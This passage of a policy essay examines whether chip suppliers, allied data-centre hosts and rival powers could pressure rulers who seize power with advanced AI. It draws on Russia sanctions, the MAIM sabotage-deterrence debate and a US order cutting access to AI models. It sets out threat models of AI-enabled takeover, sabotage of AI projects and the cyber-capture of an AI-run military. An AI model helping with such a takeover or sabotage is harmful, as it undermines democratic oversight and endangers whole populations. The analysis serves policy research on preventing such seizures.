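Simola's *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026) finds more damage. Western governments froze about half of Russia's foreign exchange reserves, and foreign lending to the country collapsed. Chinese suppliers raised their prices for sanctioned goods by 40 to 60 per cent more than for other products. Yet Simola agrees that the costs have not been high enough to halt the war. RUSI's *Why Economic Pain Won't Stop Russia's War* questions the belief that enough economic pain makes a government change its aims. Russia's economy was struggling by autumn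 2026, according to the *Autumn Forecast* from wiiw, the Vienna institute where Astrov works. In November the EU was still bringing forward new sanctions (Euronews, *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package*, 2026).

Russia held out against sanctions partly because China replaced the West as a trading partner, accounting for 35 per cent of Russia's foreign trade by 2024. The sanctioning governments also protected their own economies. About a quarter of the enriched uranium used in American nuclear power stations came from Russia, so the US ban on Russian uranium allowed waivers until 2028. Western governments did not sanction Russian titanium because Boeing and Airbus need it.

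A coalition against Washington would be much weaker. Astrov puts the West's share of world output at under 60 per cent, down from 75 per cent in the Cold War. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the remaining Western countries would have perhaps a third. Their banks also depend on the dollar, which Washington would control. If these countries' hospitals, companies and armed forces ran on American AI models, they might find the models harder to give up than uranium.

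Outside powers might also act too late. The EU did not ban most imports of Russian crude oil until December 2022, more than nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" in a state that has superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because whoever controlled it could subvert any political or military authority, and a similar delay could give them time to do so.

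Simola would widen the sanctions, since they still don't cover 40 per cent of the EU's pre-war trade with Russia. But Astrov would offer to lift some in return for concessions, because each new sanction leaves the EU with less trade to threaten. Astrov's approach seems more useful to an enforcer that wants a specific political act, such as an election. Brewer likewise thinks leverage depends on a credible threat to impose sanctions or a credible promise to lift them.

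### Three possible enforcers

Three groups of outsiders might have some influence over new rulers in Washington or Beijing.

| Possible enforcer | What it could withhold | How soon that would hurt | Would an election promise satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the chip supply chain | AI chips and the machines that make them | Months for chips, years for machines | Probably, because their companies would want to resume sales |
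| Allies and hosts of data centres | Computing power, military bases and diplomatic support | Hours for a data centre, longer for the rest | Probably for democracies, but autocratic hosts would want something else |
| Rival powers | Restraint from sabotaging AI projects | Hours to months | Probably not, because they fear the AI more than the way its owners took power |

### States that supply chips

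The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. According to ORF America's *Beyond ASML*, both the American companies that design the most advanced chips and the Taiwanese factories that make them depend on these machines. The Netherlands could therefore stop sales of new machines without first building a coalition, an advantage no single country had in the market for Russian oil.

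The effect would be slow, however. Chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. If Taiwan stopped deliveries, the new rulers would run short of new chips within months. If the Netherlands stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep producing chips until they needed parts or had to expand. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That could matter a great deal if the group still needed more computing power to complete its takeover, but very little otherwise.

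According to Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints*, nobody has tested how far middle powers, the countries below the two superpowers, can use such chokepoints. In the best-known negotiation, between 2022 and 2024, Washington wanted the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China. The United States also has ways to retaliate. Its export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Taiwan would take the greatest risk, because it counts on American help against a Chinese invasion.

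The Netherlands could instead threaten to relax its controls on China. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that even a hint of this would shift leverage overnight. The threat would be quick to make and might alarm officials in Washington who fear Chinese AI. But a democracy might hesitate to punish one seizure of power by strengthening an autocracy.

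If the takeover happened in China, the suppliers would have less to cut off, because they already withhold the most advanced machines. They could offer to sell those machines in return for political change, but they imposed the export controls for security reasons and would be unlikely to lift them in exchange for an election date.

### Allies and hosts of data centres

A government can cut the power to a data centre on its territory or send in the police. An essay published by Forethought in 2026 sets out a plan, mainly for Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to use this and other kinds of leverage to stop the United States from dominating its allies. Those allies could use the same leverage against a group that had seized power in the United States.

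Forethought proposes that allies support American foreign policy, invest in the companies that make the best AI models, and host data centres in return for guaranteed access to those models, so that losing these allies would hurt the United States. If Washington still denied them access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Later, they would demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement. Forethought accepts that the threat to supply China is far outside what governments would consider today.

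If a country's economy runs on American models, both the country and the company that supplies them lose more if the company cuts it off. A government that hosts American companies' computing power controls only what is on its soil, and most of those companies' capacity is in the United States. One reader of the essay suggests that Britain could take over Google DeepMind, which is registered there, but that would not give Britain control of Google's data centres in the United States.

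Some hosts do not hold competitive elections. One of the largest foreign projects is in Abu Dhabi, where a data centre was under construction in late 2025, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The rulers of the United Arab Emirates would be very unlikely to close it because Americans had lost the right to choose their government. They might threaten to close it to get more chips or weapons.

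Democratic allies would be more likely to object to the takeover, but also more likely to accept a promise of elections. Countries that rely on American protection would want a reason to stay on good terms with the new rulers, and an election date would give them one.

### Rival powers and sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a more dangerous kind of pressure, in which rival states threaten sabotage against any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually attacks on other targets. Hendrycks has since suggested that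 the trigger might be a project in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

Such a threat differs from an anti-coup rule because it responds to the AI project, so an elected president would face the same threat as a junta with the same project. The conditions for lifting it also differ, since the new rulers would have to slow the project or admit inspectors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival if the United States alone had powerful AI. The Chinese government would therefore care about an American election only if it expected the winner to be less threatening.

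Critics doubt that the threat would work even for its intended purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that rivals could not monitor the trigger, because AI takes over research gradually, no single step clearly crosses a line, and even developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar objection. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this uncertainty with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

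MIRI also thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers could restore a damaged model from a saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress. Political scientists at RAND, a US research organisation, add that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

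Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals do not have to stop a project for good. Delay would give states time to negotiate inspections, and a country that had to protect its data centres from attack would have less to spend on research. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a threat can deter even if its trigger is vague. Washington has never said exactly what would bring retaliation, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the US power grid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow progress, not halt it permanently. It warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

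Delay could also help against a seizure of power if it kept the new rulers dependent on engineers and suppliers for longer. But foreign intelligence services would have to discover who controlled the systems, which is even harder than measuring what the systems can do. A rival state might also welcome a takeover that left the country divided. The threat of a foreign attack would give the plotters a good excuse for secrecy and emergency powers.

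*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an AI-run military could give the attacker control of it. A foreign state could gain control this way without helping the people who wanted their elected government back.

### Whether advanced AI would end outside dependence

Chip suppliers and allies have leverage only while the country with the most advanced AI still needs them. Forethought starts by assuming that it eventually would not need them. In its default scenario, American companies develop superintelligence, and the United States might come to produce 99 per cent of world output. Robots could build the factories the country now lacks, and AI could design substitutes for foreign machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a leading country could make a temporary advantage permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented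 scale or shaping international rules while it had the influence.

Forethought also gives the opposing case, that other countries could stay rich enough to bargain for a long time. AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, physical labour, specialist knowledge and established suppliers, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that develop general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the gains, and competing AI companies might drive down one another's prices. But this argument assumes that other countries still have access to the best AI, which hostile new rulers could deny them.

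The two positions are easier to reconcile if they describe different periods. Even with excellent designs, building a working chip factory takes time, so some dependence would probably continue after the takeover. Nobody knows whether it would last for months or decades. Forethought expects the allies' leverage to shrink the longer they wait, so they would have to act early, when they were least sure that anyone had seized power.

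Forethought's fallback is to press the United States to build superintelligence that refuses to help it attack other countries. This would rely on a limit built into the AI instead of the threat of a penalty. Forethought admits that the limit would hold only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, and they would then have handed political and military power to a machine. The limit would also not protect Americans unless the AI refused to help with a takeover at home.

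### Smaller states that rent their AI

The many countries that will have to rent advanced AI from abroad are in a different position. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that about two weeks later the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July.

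The order shows how quickly a supplier's government can act, although it had nothing to do with a coup. A ministry that relied on an American model could lose access within hours, whereas sanctions on trade and finance take weeks or months to hurt. The list of approved organisations shows that Washington can also restore access selectively, which it would need to do to reward a junta for meeting a condition.

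The law behind the order is unsettled. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts that export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may use this power. A plotter abroad could not know whether a coup would lead to a cut-off, which weakens deterrence. Officials could also restore access in return for anything they wanted, such as minerals or a military base.

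A junta could avoid the threat altogether by downloading a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. The best downloadable models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that US restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign customers. Washington cannot cut off a customer that has switched. Beijing could not switch off a downloaded model either, although it could withhold newer versions and technical help.

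The junta would still need computers to run the model. A country with few data centres would have to import chips or rent computing power, so foreign suppliers would keep some leverage. But installed chips keep working, and a plotter in a small state may not need the newest model or many chips. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage over governments that run their administration on rented systems and have no replacement ready.

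If the supplier's government did impose a penalty, an election promise would probably be enough to get it lifted. The AI company would want its customer back, and American officials have often preferred to keep working with a junta. A supplier that had helped the plotters would not impose a penalty.

### Election promises without an enforcer

If nobody outside the country could penalise the new rulers, they would have reason to promise elections mainly to people at home whose cooperation they still needed. After a takeover with AI, these people might include the engineers who maintain the systems, employees of AI companies and judges, as well as the citizens and fellow officers whom coup leaders have always had to win over.

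In the United States, the rulers would not have to invent a transition timetable, because the law already sets election dates. They could announce that the next election would go ahead as planned, much as Micheletti did in Honduras. People who might have resisted could then decide to wait for the vote. The promise would be most useful while those people could still stop the takeover, and the rulers would have less reason to keep it as AI replaced the people who could resist. In China, where voters do not choose the national leadership, new rulers would be more likely to promise to respect the Communist Party's procedures.

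Allied governments could use the new rulers' promise of an election to justify continued trade and intelligence sharing, even if they could not enforce it. That would help the rulers, but it would not give them a strong reason to hold an election they might lose.

### Proposals for an international response

Few proposals from 2026 deal with how other countries should respond to a seizure of power with AI. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues focused on safeguards that AI developers and governments could adopt beforehand. Newer work on middle powers is mostly about access to AI or protection from cyberattacks.

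Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) comes closest. It proposes that a loose network including the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, which already shares information about AI risks, take on international crisis response and support cross-border rapid response teams. But it says the existing network is "not designed for political action", and it addresses cyber threats rather than seizures of power. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) argues that middle powers should form partnerships around complementary strengths. Such a partnership could give enforcers a way to coordinate, but its members would still need to agree on a trigger, a penalty and an exit condition.

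Chatham House's February paper recommends four approaches for middle powers, including specialising in one part of the AI supply chain and aligning with a superpower. Specialising could give a country something to withhold as a penalty, but a country aligned with a superpower would be less willing to penalise that superpower.

Governments that wanted such a rule could make commitments before a crisis, when Brewer thinks leverage is strongest. Chip suppliers could agree to suspend deliveries to any country whose leaders closed the legislature or cancelled a scheduled election, and hosts could write the same condition into data centre contracts. This would reduce delay and disagreement, though not the fear of retaliation. The conditions for lifting a suspension would have to be stricter than in most anti-coup rules. ECOWAS could threaten Mali again after a broken promise because Mali still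 needed its neighbours, but new rulers who secured new chip deliveries by naming an election date might no longer need their suppliers when that date arrived.
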